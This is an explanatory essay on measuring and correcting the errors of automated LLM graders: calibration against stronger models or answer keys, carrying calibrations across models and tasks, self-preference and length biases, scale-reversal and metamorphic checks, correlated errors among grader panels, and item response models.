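Human marks are expensive, so some researchers calibrate a cheap grader against a stronger model. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) did this with 1,700 answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 5. Morandi simulated the cheap grader with a formula that lowered GPT-4's scores, made the scale nonlinear, raised the scores of some wordy answers and added noise.

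On 200 test answers, the simulated grader scored 0.71 points too low on average, with an average absolute error of 0.74. A linear correction estimated from 100 anchors cut that error to 0.36, and using 1,500 anchors made no difference. A small neural network, which can fit a curve, cut it to 0.34 with 100 anchors and 0.32 with 1,500. These results show that the methods can correct roughly the kind of error that Morandi built into the simulated grader, but they provide no evidence about how real graders err.

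Morandi's fitted slope was 0.84 with 1,500 anchors, and most of its shortfall from 1 came from noise in the simulated grader's scores. The paper interprets a slope below 1 as a sign that the grader compresses the scale, but its regression predicts the reference from the grader's score, the reverse of the regressions above. In that direction, a compressing grader with no noise would have a slope *above* 1, because its scores would need stretching to match the reference. Noise in the grader's scores pulls the slope down. The slopes in the two directions multiply to the squared correlation, which was about 0.80, so the slope in the usual direction is about 0.80/0.84, or 0.95. This means the grader hardly compressed the scale overall.

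The larger limitation is that calibration against GPT-4 can only make a grader agree with GPT-4. Suppose an answer deserves 3 points, GPT-4 gives it 4 and the cheap grader gives it 3.3. Calibration would raise the cheap grader's score to 4 and more than triple its error.

A stronger model is also likely to share the cheap grader's mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted score and writes no explanation. They took Jev's most confident wrong scores from the seven sets with ordered levels and checked how three language models had scored the same items. The language models had given the same wrong score 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies did so 94.8% of the time. An auditor who used one of those as the reference would have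 recorded nearly all of these errors as correct.

Dev and colleagues tuned grading prompts on artificial examples. GPT-4.1 wrote answers meant to deserve a given score, and o4-mini checked the scores. An optimisation program then rewrote the grading prompt to minimise the error on these examples. Measured against expert marks, the tuned prompts had larger errors than the simple prompt in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, although the difference was sometimes tiny. For GPT-4o on student essays, the error rose from 11.9% to 33.3% of the range.

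In metrology, a calibrated instrument can serve as the reference for a less accurate one, and its uncertainty carries over to that instrument. To apply this to graders, one would first measure the stronger model's offset, gain and scatter against human marks on the same kind of work. The stronger model could then score thousands of anchors for a cheaper grader at little cost. Morandi's study skips the first step and treats GPT-4's scores as a stand-in for human ratings.

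## Whether a calibration carries over to other models and tasks

A developer who has measured a grader's errors on one batch of answers will usually want to apply the result to another, which may come from a newer model or cover a different subject. The grader's errors may differ on the new batch. Medical laboratories have the same problem when they check their instruments with manufactured samples instead of patients' blood.

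Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood, and doctors measure it to diagnose heart attacks. In China, a national centre sends control samples to hundreds of laboratories to see whether their troponin tests agree. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2014), in *Commutability of Possible External Quality Assessment Materials for Cardiac Troponin Measurement*, measured one of these controls and pooled patient serum with the same commercial tests. The table gives the readings from two of these tests, in nanograms per millilitre.

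| Sample | Beckman Access | Abbott Architect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled patient serum | 8.41 | 9.89 | 1.2 |
| Processed control | 0.57 | 6.87 | 12.1 |

On 61 individual patients' samples, Architect also read about 1.2 times as high as Access. A laboratory that used the control to bring Architect into line with Access would divide every Architect result by 12, and would then report about a tenth of the Access value for real patients.

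Metrologists call a reference material *commutable* if instruments respond to it as they do to ordinary samples. A material is commutable only for particular pairs of measurement procedures, as Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) stress in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification*. In the troponin study, pooled patient serum was commutable for all six pairs of tests, purified troponin diluted in serum was commutable for two, and the processed control for none.

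With a grader, the two procedures are the grader and whatever sets the reference value, such as human markers or an answer key. Reference items are commutable if the grader makes the same errors on them as on ordinary outputs of the same true value. The blank answers that Qwen2.5 72B often passed are not commutable. Answers from another language model are much more like ordinary outputs, but the grader may still make different errors on them.

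Laboratories can test for commutability directly. Vierbaum, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment*, sent German laboratories fresh, unprocessed serum along with the usual processed samples for three hormones. They used a reference method to find the true values and compared the errors on the two kinds of sample. The tolerances came from clinical guidelines and were 15% for testosterone and 20% for the other two hormones. The processed samples were suitable for most combinations of hormone and test manufacturer, unsuitable for two and inconclusive for four. An auditor could test a grader the same way by mixing reference items with ordinary outputs, having people mark both, and checking whether the grader's errors on the two differ by more than a tolerance set in advance.

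### When the mix of answers changes

Lee and colleagues argue that a calibration can carry over even to a system that is much better or worse than the one it came from. Whether it does depends on which figures the developer reuses. For example, with the grader that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, 75% of the passed answers are correct if half of the system's answers are correct. If 90% of the system's answers are correct, 96% of the passed answers are correct. The grader passes the same shares of correct and wrong answers in both cases, but a developer who reused the 75% would be wrong about the better system.

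Sensitivity and specificity don't have this problem, because each describes the grader's verdicts on only one kind of answer, right or wrong. The Rogan–Gladen correction therefore works for any mix of the two, provided that the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or type of prompt could also affect the errors. Suppose a grader passes 90% of correct answers, 20% of short wrong ones and 50% of long wrong ones. A calibration set with equal numbers of short and long answers would put its false-pass rate at 35%. If a new system is right half the time and gives long answers 90% of the time, the grader passes 68.5% of its answers. The correction then estimates the system's accuracy at 61%, 11 points above the true 50%.

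Lee and colleagues suggest calibrating separately on short and long answers, correcting each group and then combining them. In this example, that gives the correct figure, 50%. But the method only works for features that the developer has thought of, and each group needs its own human labels.

### When the model changes

The feature Fiedler examined is the model that wrote the answers, which developers can hardly avoid changing. A developer choosing between an existing model and a challenger might calibrate the grader only on the existing model and use the same error rates for both, which halves the labelling.

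If the grader's error rates on the challenger's answers are different, its pass rate will differ from what the calibration predicts. The correction divides by J, so it also divides this discrepancy by J:

error in corrected accuracy = [θ × difference in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × difference in specificity] / J

Here θ is the challenger's true accuracy, J comes from the calibration, and each difference is the challenger's rate minus the calibrated one. Dividing by J turns a 5-point discrepancy in the pass rate into an error of about 6 points when J = 0.8 and 25 points when J = 0.2. Fiedler shows that any method that uses a shared calibration to recover the true gap from the pass rates must divide by J, so no other formula can avoid this.

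Fiedler simulated comparisons in which the second model was truly 5 points more accurate than the first, and the grader's sensitivity equalled its specificity. J was 0.3 on the first model's answers. As J on the second model's answers rose, the shared correction became steadily worse. By the time the difference reached 0.3, the corrected gap was further from the truth than the raw one. The arithmetic is easy to follow with true accuracies of 70% and 75% and a calibration on the first model:

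| J on first model | J on second model | Raw gap (points) | Corrected gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 2.8 | 9.2 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 9.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | −1.0 | −3.3 |

A difference of 0.05 in J does little harm when J is 0.8 but nearly doubles the gap when J is 0.3.

The biology comparison described earlier was one of eight that Fiedler ran on real answers to MMLU-Pro questions, covering four subjects and two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote out their reasoning and chose an answer, and Fiedler removed the final letter before giving the rest to the graders. The benchmark's answer key supplied the true values, and Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. The shared correction took each grader's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models. Gaps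 in the table are Gemma 3 12B's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Subject | Grader | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | True gap | Gap after shared correction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.3 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.3 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | 4.8 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
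| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | 4.8 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Law | Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 | 2.6 | 12.6 (−7.1 to 37.4) |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | 0.39 | 0.49 | 2.6 | −8.1 (−17.7 to 1.1) |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 | 1.2 | 20.8 (12.2 to 31.9) |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | 0.37 | 0.43 | 1.2 | 2.9 (−4.6 to 10.8) |

Six of the eight intervals miss the true gap. In mathematics and biology, all four put the less accurate model clearly ahead.

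Most of the error in biology came from differences in sensitivity. Both graders passed about 98% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. With Mistral Large's error rates, the formula predicts that Gemma's corrected accuracy will be 46 points too low. The actual estimate was 52 points too low, at 24% instead of 77%.

Both graders failed a quarter of Gemma's correct biology answers, so the cause may be the answers themselves. Fiedler's prompt asked whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the right answer, while the key recorded only whether the final letter was right. An answer with the right letter but thin or faulty reasoning is correct according to the key, but a grader that follows the prompt should fail it. If Gemma gave many such answers, part of the difference in J reflects a mismatch between the reference value and what the graders judged.

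Two small, ageing models are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, but reusing a calibration also caused large errors with Li's coding agents, described earlier. Fiedler's results show that a developer can't take for granted the constant error rates that Lee and colleagues assumed, though the results don't contradict their mathematics.

### Checking the difference in J

Fiedler proposes two checks to make before relying on a shared calibration. J should be reasonably large on each model's answers, and the confidence interval for the difference in J should include zero. Fiedler describes the second check as necessary but not sufficient, and the data support this. Only the two biology intervals excluded zero. The other six cases passed the second check, but the shared correction still missed the true gap in four of them.

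One reason is that J measures only the gain. Suppose a grader is more lenient towards one model, passing 10 percentage points more of both its correct and its wrong answers. J is the same for both models, but the offset differs by 10 points, and the correction inflates the favoured model's accuracy by 10/J points. Something like this happened in engineering, where Mistral Large passed 36% of Gemma's wrong answers and 20% of Qwen's. That difference was well beyond chance, although the interval for the difference in J included zero. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have revealed this difference, and Fiedler recommends reporting both.

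The check also needs many labels. Suppose J is 0.4, half of the answers are wrong and only the specificity differs between the models. To keep the error this causes below 3 points, the two specificities must be within 2.4 points of each other. If specificity is about 70%, confirming such a close match would take about 2,800 labeled wrong answers from each model. With a grader this weak, a shared calibration can't show which of two similarly accurate models is better.

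Once a developer has labelled answers from both models, PPI++ can use those labels directly. With as many labels as the shared correction used, its intervals contained the true gap in seven of Fiedler's eight comparisons. A reusable calibration therefore saves labels mainly when a developer tests the same models repeatedly, after first checking that the grader treats them alike.

### When the task changes

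Error rates from one subject can be badly wrong for another, even with the same grader and the same model. Qwen answered 31% of Fiedler's questions on law correctly, but the grader, Mistral Large, passed 70% of its answers. The grader passed 66% of Qwen's wrong answers in law, 43% in mathematics and 20% in engineering. Correcting the 70% pass rate with the error rates from law gives 22%. Using the error rates from mathematics gives 52%, and using those from engineering gives 111%, which is impossible.

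Unlike an impossible result, the 52% looks plausible, and the developer could not tell from the pass rate or the mathematics calibration that anything was wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* recommends evaluating a grader for the specific task before relying on it.

### Graders that favour their own answers

A grader may give higher scores to answers that its own model wrote. In the straight-line model, this self-preference is an extra offset that applies only to that model's answers, so calibrating on other models' answers can't reveal it.

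Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own answers may really be better. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove differences in quality. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from the others, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers recorded how often a model chose its own answer both times, then subtracted a baseline rate at which the same model chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

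Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no statistically significant bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. Models that were better at judging answers weren't consistently fairer. Thirteen models could pick the clearly better of two answers at least 80% of the time. Six of these favoured their own answers by more than 8 percentage points, four favoured other models' by more than 8, and three were in between. An auditor therefore can't correct for self-preference by using the same figure for every model.

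These figures depend on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro being right about which answers are equally good, and the two models' scores had a correlation of only 0.66. Three human experts grouped 1,000 answers, many of them close calls, by quality, and their groupings agreed with the automated classification on 79.8% of pairs.

The baseline also removes less than Yang and colleagues intended. They meant it to cancel the grader's general preferences, such as one for long answers. But it counts every pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one. Those preferences therefore average out, leaving a baseline equal to half the share of pairs on which the grader chose consistently. If LongCat favors detailed answers and also writes them, this method will record self-preference even if LongCat would favor the same answers just as much from another model.

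A better control is to see how other graders rate the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) does this for medical answers by comparing the rank a grader gives its own model's answer with the average rank from outside graders. On one set of specialist questions, all eight graders ranked their own models' answers higher than outside graders did, by 1.22 positions on average. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced this gap slightly, by 0.09 positions, so graders evidently favour their own models' answers even when the names are hidden.

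Some apparent self-preference comes from confusion about the question. A model that gets a mathematics problem wrong is likely to judge any answer to it poorly, including its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by using models of matching ability as stand-ins. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, measured self-preference fell by 99% on average, although Qwen2.5 72B still had a preference of 20%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, seven of the 11 models still showed significant self-preference.

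A grader may pass more of its own model's wrong answers because it overrates that model's writing or because the questions are too hard for it. A grader from another company may not have the first problem, but the same questions may be too hard for it too. Whatever the cause, to correct the first grader's results the developer needs a false-pass rate measured on its own model's wrong answers.

### Estimating several offsets at once

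A grader's preference for longer answers also adds an offset, but this offset grows with the length of the answer. Suppose a grader adds half a point for every 100 words, and a developer has calibrated it on 200-word answers. It will overrate a model that writes 500-word answers by 1.5 points. People may also prefer longer answers, sometimes for good reasons, so the grader is in error only to the extent that its preference is stronger than theirs.

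*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a way to estimate such offsets together. It builds up a statistical model one term at a time, using the example of a fictional researcher who marks answers from 1 to 10 and has automated graders mark them too.

The first step is to estimate each grader's severity. The model gives every answer a position on a hidden continuous scale, which cutpoints divide into the ten marks:

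log-odds of a mark of j or lower = cutpoint j − position

A harsh grader moves every answer down the hidden scale by the same amount. If the grader is one unit harsher than the human, an answer with a 50% chance of getting at least a 7 from the human has a 27% chance from the grader. A 90% chance of reaching some other mark becomes 77%. The shift has less effect on marks that an answer is almost certain to reach, so a constant offset on the hidden scale can fit a grader whose line bends at the ends. The cutpoints can also be unevenly spaced, so the step from 5 to 6 need not be as large as the step from 9 to 10.

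The next step adds a term for the model that wrote the answer, so the position is now the sum of an overall average, a grader term and an author term. A single fit then estimates both how harsh the grader is and which model gives better answers.

To detect self-preference, Dubois and colleagues add a term for each pairing of grader and author. The idea is easiest to see with invented average marks, where grader A comes from the same family as model A, and grader B from the same family as model B:

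| Marker | Model A's answers | Model B's answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Grader A | 7.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Grader B | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |

Subtracting one model's score from the other's within a row cancels that grader's severity. Compared with the human, grader A favours model A by 1 point and grader B favours model B by half a point. Without the human marks, the researcher would know only that the two graders' gaps between the models differ by 1.5 points, not how much of that difference came from each grader.

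To study the effect of length, Dubois and colleagues switch to graders that choose between two answers. They add the difference in length, multiplied by a slope that can differ between graders, to the log-odds of choosing the first answer. They measure length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. With a slope of 0.5 per 100 tokens, a grader choosing between two otherwise equal answers that differ by 200 tokens will pick the longer one 73% of the time.

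The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each term. Dubois and colleagues also show how to pool information across graders of the same type, so that a grader with few marks still gets a usable estimate. The researcher fits the model with and without a term and compares how well each version predicts marks left out of the fit.

All the data in the paper are simulated, so the examples show how to do the analysis but not how large these offsets are in practice. The basic model also includes a separate shift for each grader but not a separate gain, so it would describe a grader that compresses the scale inaccurately unless the researcher added a term for that.

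A developer can apply the length slope to a new model's answers if their lengths are within the range already tested. However, an author term estimated for model A can't be applied to model C, so the developer needs new labels for answers by each new author.

### What a calibration certificate would specify

A certificate for a grader would have to state what the developer calibrated and which outputs the result applies to. The table shows an example certificate with Fiedler's figures for Mistral Large on engineering questions.

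| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Grader and set-up | Mistral Large, with the exact version and prompt; reads the reasoning without the final letter; one verdict per answer |
| Source of true values | The benchmark's answer key, which covers the final letter only |
| Reference items | Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to about 320 engineering questions |
| Error rates (95% intervals) | Sensitivity 65% (56% to 73%); specificity 80% (74% to 85%) |
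| Test on another model | Specificity 16 points lower on Gemma 3 12B's answers (7 to 25 points) |
| Valid for | Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to similar engineering questions |

A grader that awards points would need an offset, a gain and a measure of scatter instead of the two error rates. The certificate should also give the range of answer lengths and record whether the grader and any model it will grade come from the same developer. If the developer has tested another model, the certificate should include the largest acceptable difference in error rates, because that depends on J and on how close a comparison the developer wants to make.

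Changing the grader's prompt or version would invalidate the certificate. A new version of the graded model would also invalidate it until someone had labelled enough of the new version's answers to check that the grader still made the same errors.

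## Checks that need no known true value

Every check so far has compared a grader's scores with values that someone established in another way, but many outputs have no such value. An auditor may still know that one version of an answer is worse than another, or that two versions deserve the same score. Analytical chemists often have to work with this kind of partial knowledge.

### Standard additions

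Suppose a chemist wants to measure the lead in a sample of river water. In pure water the instrument's reading rises by one unit per microgram of lead, but other substances in the river water weaken its response. The chemist can add a known amount of lead to the sample and see how far the reading rises. Chemists call this the method of standard additions.

If x is the unknown amount and d is the amount added, the linear model gives:

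reading before = a + b × x

reading after = a + b × (x + d)

The difference between the readings is b × d, so dividing it by d gives the gain, b. The chemist then divides the first reading by the gain to estimate x. For example, a sample with 10 micrograms of lead reads 8. Adding another 10 micrograms raises the reading to 16, so the gain is 0.8 and the estimate is 8/0.8 = 10 micrograms, the true amount.

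The subtraction also cancels the offset, a. If something else in the water adds 4 units to every reading, the two readings become 12 and 20. The gain still comes out as 0.8, but the estimate is now 12/0.8 = 15. The error is a/b = 4/0.8 = 5. More additions would not expose it, because all the readings would still lie on one straight line.

*Standard additions* (2009), a technical brief by the Royal Society of Chemistry's Analytical Methods Committee, calls a change in the slope a rotational effect and a constant background a translational effect. Standard additions correct only the rotational effect, so the committee tells chemists to eliminate any background separately. They should also check beforehand that the response is linear, and ideally add at least five times as much analyte as the sample already contains.

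### Inserting an error into an answer of unknown quality

An auditor can test a grader on an answer of unknown quality by inserting one more error and seeing how far the score falls. Suppose an error that should lower the score by 10 points lowers it from 62 to 54. The gain is then 8/10, or 0.8. The two scores don't determine the grader's offset, which would be 14 if the original answer deserved 60 points, 2 if it deserved 75 and −10 if it deserved 90.

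A chemist can often measure the background with a blank, a sample that contains none of the substance. An empty answer may not work as a blank for an automated grader because, as described earlier, some graders treat empty answers quite differently from ordinary ones.

Even the gain is hard to measure, because the auditor has to know how many points the grader should deduct for the error. Sometimes this is clear from the rubric, for instance when it gives two points for a step that the auditor can delete. Otherwise the size of the error is a matter of opinion. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) rates the severity of factual errors on a nine-level scale, where a wrong year for a major event counts as moderate and a wrong central claim as major. In a pilot study, human rating reliably distinguished only six of the nine levels.

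People and models also score the same errors differently. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people scored items with a colour error about 20 points lower than items with an error about someone's age. GPT-4o scored the two kinds almost the same. If an auditor used people's ratings to set the size of each error, GPT-4o's gain would depend on which kind of error the auditor inserted.

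Two graders' gains can be compared without knowing the true size of an error, but only if both graders weigh that kind of error in the same way relative to others. If they do, and the same error lowers one grader's score by 8 points and the other's by 4, the unknown size cancels and the first grader's gain is twice the second's. The results for colour and age suggest that graders may not share the same relative weights.

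So an auditor can often test only whether a score moves in the expected direction. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers paired responses with questions on a different skill and scored them again. A response that no longer answers the question should lose points, but nobody can say exactly how many.

Pass/fail graders are an exception, because one serious error makes any answer wrong. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes a test of whether graders check the reasoning in mathematical solutions or only the final answer. The researchers made four copies of each of 720 solutions and put a different type of error in each copy. In one copy, they changed a single number in the middle of the solution and left the final answer correct. A grader that checks the steps should fail that copy, however good the original was.

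Such copies are zero references, so the pass rate on them measures the offset for that kind of error. The gain remains unknown. If the grader passes 20% of the altered copies and 65% of the originals, the 45-point difference equals J times the share of originals that are correct. J could be 0.45 if every original is correct, or 0.75 if 60% are.

### Changes that should leave the score alone

Software testers face a similar problem when they don't know a program's correct output. In metamorphic testing, they run the program on related inputs and check whether the outputs are related as they should be. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Replacing a word with a synonym should not change the label, whatever the correct label is. Testers can generate very many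 such cases because nobody has to check each one by hand. *SANE* (2026) applies automated metamorphic testing to graders.

One such test changes the style of an answer while keeping its content. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer in three ways: with grammar errors, in informal language, and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both now old, scored the originals and the rewrites from 1 to 10. The prompt included an instruction not to penalise grammar, spelling, style or informal language. The table shows how many points the essays lost on average.

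| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

All six losses were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, only one of the 12 comparisons was significant, a loss of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics. One such result in 12 could easily be chance. But both graders gave nearly full marks to most of the mathematics answers, which could have hidden a small penalty, since an answer that would score above 10 if the scale allowed it can lose a little and still get 10.

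The effect size reported for Llama's penalty on informal essays implies that the losses had a standard deviation of only about 0.45 points, so nearly every essay lost about two points. An extra offset for informal writing would produce this pattern. However, the test measures only the difference between the offsets for formal and informal essays, so a grader that scores formal essays two points too high and informal ones accurately would produce the same result.

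The test also depends on the two versions being equal. Jadhav and colleagues tried to preserve the content, which is easy to confirm for an equation but harder for an essay. A casual paraphrase can make an essay's argument less precise, so some of the lost points might be deserved.

Reversing the scale avoids this difficulty because the answer doesn't change. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) renumbered rubrics so that 1 meant excellent instead of 5. They converted the new scores back by subtracting them from 6 (or from 11 on a ten-point scale). A grader that follows the descriptions should give the same result both ways.

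Some scores would change even without the reversal, because graders don't always give the same output the same score. Kim and colleagues therefore also ran each grader twice with the original rubric and compared the two rates of exact agreement. They tested seven graders on five benchmarks. The table shows four of the graders on SummEval, where they scored news summaries from 1 to 5, and MT-Bench, where they scored conversations from 1 to 10.

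| Grader | SummEval, same scale twice | SummEval, scale reversed | MT-Bench, same scale twice | MT-Bench, scale reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 95.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 74.4% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 64.3% | 52.3% |

In 34 of the 35 combinations of grader and benchmark, reversing the scale produced more disagreement than repeating the run, and in 30 of them the difference exceeded two percentage points. Gemma was by far the most repeatable of these four graders but lost much more agreement than GPT-5.4 or Qwen when the scale changed, so repeatability is weak evidence about whether a grader has this fault.

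On SummEval, six of the seven graders were least affected when checking a summary's facts against the article and most affected when judging its coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that graders are less affected when a criterion gives them something external to check against, but some of their other results don't fit this.

Scale reversal can reveal a grader's preference for certain numbers, but not its leniency. Suppose an answer deserves 3 out of 5. A grader that tends to write numbers half a point too high gives it 3.5 on the normal scale and 3.5 again on the reversed scale, which converts to 2.5. A grader that overrates the answer itself by half a point writes 3.5 on the normal scale and 2.5 on the reversed one, which converts back to 3.5. Because the second grader's two scores agree, the test does not detect its half-point error.

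In the first case, averaging the two directions gives the correct score, 3. When Kim and colleagues tried this, it usually brought scores closer to human ratings than a single run did. But averaging any two runs reduces random error, so they also compared mixing directions with averaging two runs in the same direction. None of 20 combinations showed mixing directions clearly beating both two normal runs and two reversed runs. With Gemma on RewardBench, mixing directions was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than two normal runs but only 0.2 points more accurate than two reversed ones. Most of the gain there seems to have come from the reversed scale working better, not from errors cancelling. The researchers point out that the two errors cancel completely only if they are equal and opposite, which reversing a scale doesn't guarantee.

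### Agreement among graders

Rerunning a grader on the same answers repeats its offset, as the audits of essay scoring found. Comparing it with other graders reveals only the difference between their offsets. If one grader scores 10 points too high and another 12, their scores differ by 2 points on average, and an auditor might conclude that both are nearly right.

Graders do share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine graders were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.391, which determines how many independent graders the panel is worth:

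effective number = number of graders / [1 + (number of graders − 1) × average correlation]

For nine graders this gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. The shared errors also favored one label. "Contradiction" was correct for only 16.5% of the items, but it made up 51% of the wrong labels on items that all nine graders got wrong. Adding more graders with the same tendency would increase the panel's confidence but not its accuracy.

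Choosing more varied graders has limited benefit. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also tested a panel of ten open models, which was equivalent to 3.5 independent graders. Changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors. An auditor also needs an answer key to calculate the effective number of independent graders, because without the key nobody can tell shared errors from shared correct verdicts.

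The pattern of disagreement can still help decide which verdicts people should check. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) give each of a panel's verdicts a risk score calculated without labels. The score rises when the panel is uncertain, when a grader's confidence doesn't match what the other graders' verdicts would predict, and when changes such as swapping the order of the answers alter the verdict. On questions from MMLU, the majority vote was wrong 23.0% of the time overall, but only 6.2% of the time in the half with the lowest risk scores. Ranking the verdicts by a simpler measure of uncertainty gave an error rate of 7.9% in the lowest-risk half.

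Ba and colleagues could calculate these error rates only because the benchmarks have answer keys. The risk score ranks verdicts but doesn't show how many in the safest half are wrong. Their model also estimates a hidden preference for each pair of answers, which they describe as the panel's consensus, not the correct verdict.

### Item response models

Researchers in educational testing estimate hidden qualities with item response theory, which works out students' abilities and the difficulty of questions from the pattern of answers. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply it to graders. Their model places outputs on a hidden scale of quality, like the model for self-preference described earlier. It calls the cutpoints thresholds and adds a multiplier, discrimination:

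log-odds of a score of k or higher = discrimination × (quality − threshold for k)

Discrimination measures how sharply the grader separates good outputs from bad ones. Quality and threshold affect the scores only through their difference, so adding 1 to every quality and every threshold leaves the scores unchanged. Doubling every quality and threshold while halving the discrimination also leaves the scores unchanged. The scores therefore cannot determine the zero or the unit of the quality scale.

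Choi and colleagues set the zero point and unit of the quality scale by assuming that the qualities follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Zero is then the average quality of the outputs in the sample, and one unit is the standard deviation of their quality. A lenient grader marking poor answers and a strict grader marking good ones can give the same scores, and the model's results would be the same in both cases. The self-preference model avoids this by including a human marker as the reference.

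The assumption also limits what Choi and colleagues can learn from their comparison with human ratings. They fit the model to human scores as well, and measure the distance between the two distributions of estimated quality. They interpret a large distance, in some cases, as a sign that the grader is systematically lenient or strict. But the assumption centres both distributions on about zero, so a difference in leniency would mostly shift the thresholds and leave the distance almost unchanged.

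The method is better suited to testing consistency. Choi and colleagues added typos, line breaks or synonyms to the grading prompts of seven graders and checked how much the results changed. They also calculated reliability, the share of the variation in estimated quality that was not estimation error. No grader met their standards for both consistency and reliability on every criterion.

A grader could be highly reliable without measuring the right thing, and an auditor with no human ratings would have seen only the high reliability. When the graders scored generated images, their reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, well above the usual minimum of 0.7, but their scores had almost no correlation with human ratings. On text, the correlations were between 0.2 and 0.5.

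### Ranking systems without labels

Someone choosing between AI systems may need only their order, not their true scores. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove when that order can be recovered from graders' scores alone. They assume unlimited data, so they don't account for sampling error.

With two score levels, pass and fail, the argument can be drawn on a line. By the pass/fail equation, a system's expected pass rate lies between the grader's pass rate on wrong answers and its pass rate on correct ones. These two rates are unknown, but a more accurate system's expected pass rate is always closer to the second, so ranking systems by expected pass rate also ranks them by accuracy.

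This assumes that the grader is better than chance (otherwise the order would be reversed) and that its error rates are the same for every system, which Vossler and colleagues call strong constancy. The accuracies remain unknown. Pass rates of 40% and 60% could come from a perfect grader and systems with accuracies of 40% and 60%, or from the earlier grader, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and systems with accuracies of about 17% and 50%.

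A weaker assumption allows a grader to treat its own model's answers differently. The order is still recoverable with at least two graders and four systems, two of which may be the graders' own models. Call the two outside systems C and D. The order of all four then follows from this ratio:

(pass rate of the new system − pass rate of C) / (pass rate of D − pass rate of C)

The offset and gain cancel, leaving the same ratio of true accuracies. We can therefore place each grader's own model using the other grader's verdicts, and the results are comparable even if one grader is much more lenient.

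With three levels, the line becomes a triangle. Each system is a point inside it, placed by its shares of low, middle and high scores. Three more points show how the grader scores answers that truly deserve a low, middle or high score. These form a smaller triangle, and every system must lie within it, closer to a corner the more of its answers deserve that corner's score. But many triangles can enclose the same systems, and choosing a different one can change which system ranks higher.

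A small example shows how. Suppose a grader scores answers from 1 to 3 and gives two systems these results:

| | Share of 1s | Share of 2s | Share of 3s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X, as scored | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.00 |
| System Y, as scored | 40% | 15% | 45% | 2.05 |
| X, if the grader gives 1 to a quarter of answers that deserve 2 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.20 |
| Y, if the grader gives 1 to a quarter of answers that deserve 2 | 35% | 20% | 45% | 2.10 |

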